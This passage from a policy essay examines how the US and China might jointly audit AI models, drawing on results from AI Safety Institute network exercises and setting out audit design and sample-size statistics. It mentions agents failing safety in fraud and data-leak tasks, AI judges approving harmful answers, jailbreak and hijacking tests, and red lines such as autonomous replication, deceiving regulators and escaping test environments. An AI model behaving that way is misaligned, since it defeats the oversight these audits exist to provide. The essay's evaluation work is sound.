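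In the first exercise, which was meant as a rehearsal, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams then shared their code and traced the difference to how they extracted the model's answers and limited their length. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the American team, which got the highest score, had put the most work into its instructions to the model.

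The three governments were friendly and had nothing at stake. If CAISI and a laboratory in Beijing published figures ten points apart for Kimi, each would probably suspect the other of cheating, even though the gap might come from a difference in test settings. The reading test result is more worrying, because a government could make a favoured model look better just by putting more effort into testing it.

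*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the second exercise, safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not reveal which model was which. An AI judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In these cases, the judge had often approved an answer that opened with a warning but then helped with the harmful request.

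Agents did worse than chatbots. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks, and the other in about 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were generally more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin. An audit that relied on them alone could therefore have made the same behaviour look worse in Mandarin.

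The United States took no part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published one. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, two allied countries were testing a rival country's model.

Singapore looks like the most promising meeting place for the two sides. It helped lead all three exercises, and in April 2025 it hosted researchers from American and Chinese companies and universities, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus but did not test any models. China now has a body that could take part in tests, because in 2025 it set up a counterpart to the other countries' institutes (Werbach, 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*).

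### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China began discussing AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Lim and Kok describe mistrust as one of the obstacles (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

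By 10 November the two sides had agreed to set up the alert channel. Bessent also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

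An alert channel can't replace an audit, because each government decides what to report about its own country's models. Exchanging test methods would come closer to an audit, because two laboratories that used the same method on the same open weights could at least compare their results.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to find subjects on which talks between the two countries might succeed. The two countries' views overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. The overlap was moderate on external auditing, model evaluations, adversarial testing and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Privacy may therefore be a poor place for a joint audit to start, even though most bans on DeepSeek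 rest on concerns about data.

Even where Chinese and American tests overlap, they can differ in what they measure. A Chinese state-linked think tank tests whether models give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it classes this as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. The standard in American documents is whether a model helps a weapon-maker more than the internet already does. The same question might work for both tests, but the two sides would score the answer differently.

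The study's account of American policy is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

### Agreeing on what to test

No government has yet run an audit of American and Chinese models that both sides helped to design, but people have proposed or tried nearly all the parts of such an audit separately.

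The auditors would first list behaviours that both governments call unsafe, to prevent arguments after the results about whether the models did anything wrong. Good candidates are falsifying company records, following an attacker's planted instructions and breaking out of a test environment. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a statement from Beijing in which scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, had already named autonomous replication and deceiving regulators as red lines.

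Borderline cases are the difficult part. Seah and colleagues had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. In the second exercise, Canadian annotators judged Cantonese answers partly by Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so a request designed to test for piracy was legal there. Singapore AISI concluded that testers should standardise their criteria beforehand. An American-Chinese panel should agree on the criteria for each case before testing and drop any item its members cannot agree on.

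Audits need to score political content separately from security. Otherwise a model could lose security marks for what it writes about Taiwan, and readers who disagreed with the political judgment would dismiss the security result too. Yang and colleagues did something similar by scoring refusals separately from official narratives, and their experts agreed far more on the refusals. In a joint audit, each side could write questions about both governments, so the test would also detect American models repeating American positions.

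Next, the auditors would fix the questions, settings and analysis in advance, so that nobody could choose a method after seeing which one suited them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested such pre-registration after its first exercise, along with agreed rules for reporting negative results. The plan should also limit how much effort testers put into prompting each model. It could simply let every developer supply its own instructions, as Z.ai did for CAISI's mathematics tests.

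Each side should also add secret questions, so that no developer can train a model to pass. Before the audit, each side could publish a cryptographic hash of its questions, a short code computed from the file that contains them. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so when each side publishes its questions after the audit, anyone could confirm that nobody had swapped them.

Using secret questions from both sides also makes bias visible. Suppose an American model fails 10% of the American questions and 20% of the Chinese ones, while a Chinese model fails 20% of the American questions and 10% of the Chinese ones. Each side's questions favour its own model, perhaps because a developer saw them early. If both models failed 20% of the American questions and 10% of the Chinese ones, the American questions would just be harder.

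### Checking the model and hiding its maker

The auditors then have to show that the model they tested is the one people use. The closest precedent is HCSEC's matching of source code to shipped products, which was slow. Open weights make this much easier, because anyone can compare the hash of the files they downloaded with the hash of the tested files. Testers should also state whether they ran the full model or a compressed version, which can behave differently.

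The second joint exercise shows why publishing a hash of the tested model's weights matters even among friendly countries. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large as one of their two models and describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the Mistral Large models whose weights were public at the time had 123 billion. Either the name or the parameter count must be wrong, and a published hash would have shown which model they tested.

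Graders should not know who made the model they are scoring, because the label effect can influence AI judges as well as people. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing to make human assessments more objective, and they chose an AI judge from a different model family to avoid favouritism. Seah and colleagues kept the AI judges' scores separate from the main sheet that human annotators filled in, so that one kind of grader would not influence the other.

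Blinding fails when a model's answers reveal its maker. Some models give their own name when asked, and a grader who reads that Taiwan's status as part of China "will never change" can tell that the model is Chinese. The clues can also mislead, as when DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT to some early users. Auditors can replace the names with a neutral word, but they can't disguise a political answer without changing what they are scoring. Blinding therefore works much better in tests of hijacking and fraud than in tests of political answers.

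Auditors can measure how much national bias remains in the scores. They could give the same sample of transcripts to two groups of graders, telling one that the model is American and the other that it is Chinese, as Liu and colleagues did with a single chatbot. If the transcripts labeled Chinese scored five points lower, a five-point gap between real models might also come from the graders' bias.

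The tests should run in English, Chinese and at least one language that belongs to neither side. An English-only audit would have recorded Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with party talking points as 7% and missed the 26% in Chinese. Language also affects performance on ordinary tasks. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, gave seven agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages, and every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the ranking of AI models used as judges changes with the language, with GPT-4o leading in English and Gemini in Arabic and Hindi. An English audit from Washington and a Chinese audit from Beijing could therefore rank the same models differently even if both were conducted honestly.

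### Who runs the tests

CAISI has said that within the international network it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". A Chinese state laboratory would no doubt do the same for China's. Neither would believe an audit run by the other, so an audit must involve a mixed team or a third country.

Taking part in a joint audit is not enough, however, if a country cannot check the results. Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in the three joint exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring framework. If China joined on those terms, its researchers could contribute questions but would have to trust the results other institutes reported.

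Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and publish without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests themselves, and to keep working after a single project ends. For an American-Chinese audit, this suggests that each side should run the whole test on its own computers, while a team from a third country also runs it and holds the sealed questions.

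Choosing the third country would take some care, because candidates such as Britain and Japan are American allies. Singapore has the experience and good relations with both powers. Kenya is another option, because Kenyans in Pew's survey trusted the United States and China almost equally to regulate AI. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power, so somebody would have to pay for computing power without gaining control over how Kenya used it.

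In 2020, six of the nine hardware deliveries that HCSEC requested from Huawei arrived late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the late deliveries had done no harm, but it insisted that the NCSC alone must choose the products. AI auditors would need the same right, because otherwise a developer could submit only its best model.

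The last step is to publish the disagreements. The British board, which included a Huawei executive, approved its 2021 report unanimously. But an American-Chinese panel that needed unanimity might publish nothing, or only findings that no member objected to. It would do better to release every team's scores, the transcripts that are safe to share and each side's explanation of any differences in the scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did this on a small scale when it published Singapore's mathematics score from before and after the correction.

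### How many questions an audit needs

An audit with too few questions will miss real differences, and each side can then interpret the silence as it likes. Suppose that each question has a yes-or-no result, such as whether the model repeated a talking point, and that the results are independent of one another. The number of questions needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

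where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are really the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists.

Auditors need about 56 questions per model to distinguish a rate of 26% from one of 7%, and about 2,200 to distinguish 7% from 5%. The second gap is about a tenth as wide, and the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The narrower gap alone would raise the requirement about 90-fold, but it rises only about 40-fold because low rates vary less from sample to sample.

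The third joint exercise had 156 tasks per model in each language. That was enough to distinguish a model that behaved safely 46% of the time from one that did so 23% of the time, which takes about 63 tasks, but far too few to compare languages. The pass rate was about 40% in English and 35% overall, and confirming a gap of that size takes nearly 1,500 results for each rate. The exercise had 312 English results across both models, and Seah and colleagues rightly warned against relying on exact figures.

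Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to reach the target, because the answers resemble one another. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, asking 200 questions ten times each produces 2,000 answers but only as much information as about 364 independent questions.

An audit that makes many comparisons needs even more questions. Testing five behaviours in ten languages gives 50 comparisons, and two or three will probably look significant by chance even if the models are identical. A government looking for a headline could pick one of those. Dividing the 5% limit by 50 removes most of this risk, but it raises the number of questions needed from 56 to about 122 for the wide gap and from 2,200 to about 4,800 for the narrow one. Naming two or three main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory would require fewer questions.

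### Auditors that companies hire

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six American companies had agreed under a voluntary accord to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

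These auditors could make American developers more trustworthy to a customer in Germany or India. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the government reduced this conflict of interest by vetting the staff and approving the work. An audit of internal controls also differs from a cross-national comparison of models. It may show that Anthropic follows its own safety procedures, but it will not show whether Claude resists hijacking better than Kimi does. None of the six companies is Chinese.

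Published proposals would require more than the accord seems to guarantee. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators that Adan and colleagues use as a benchmark, requires that evaluators have sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose their methods and how they present results. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rivals would want a level near the top, since each assumes that the other might cheat.

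The international network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. The six companies' auditors could follow it, and so could a laboratory in Beijing, without China having to join the network.

### Secrets, updates and governments that ignore results

A joint audit might spread dangerous knowledge. A good set of questions about biological weapons reveals what a weapon-maker needs to know, and a list of jailbreaks that work on both Claude and Kimi would be useful to criminals. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute says evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

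That is harder between rivals, because each government wants to keep the details from the other country's auditors. Werbach observes that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, which neither country is likely to give up. Each government could therefore test models' hacking and biological skills on its own, and the joint audit could test only whether models refuse plainly malicious requests. The joint results would then leave out some of the risks that both sides fear most.

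Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to give Chinese auditors any access to their closed models, because they do not sell in China and accuse Chinese companies of copying their models. Huawei, by contrast, gave its source code to vetted British inspectors because it wanted British customers. A third country's team could query the closed models through the developers' ordinary services without seeing the weights. That is enough for tests of hijacking or fraud, but Adan and colleagues note that many safety checks need access to a model's internal workings, and the backdoor scanners described earlier need the weights too.

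A developer could give auditors a better-behaved version of its model than customers get. The auditors should therefore buy some of their access anonymously and compare the answers. They would also need a written promise that the developer will not degrade their answers because it suspects them of distilling the model.

Developers update hosted models often, so a result could be out of date within weeks. An audit of open weights stays valid for the files with the tested hash, but not for a version that someone has trained further. For a hosted model, the auditors could repeat a small part of the test every month with new secret questions. About 56 questions would usually be enough to detect a jump from 7% to 26%, but a slow drift from 5% to 7% would go undetected until the next full audit.

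Governments may also ignore the results. Section 1532 would keep DeepSeek off the Pentagon's systems regardless of audit results, and Chinese regulators could go on warning against Anthropic's products. France's institute recommends that evaluators establish before they start which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. The US and Chinese governments could likewise state in advance which restrictions they would lift after a good result. If a government refused to name any, it would at least make clear that it objected to who controls the model rather than how the model behaves.

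Other buyers would not have to wait for either government. A bank in Nairobi choosing between Qwen and gpt-oss to sort its customers' emails can run both on its own servers, so it has reason to worry less about who controls the developers and more about which model is easier to hijack.
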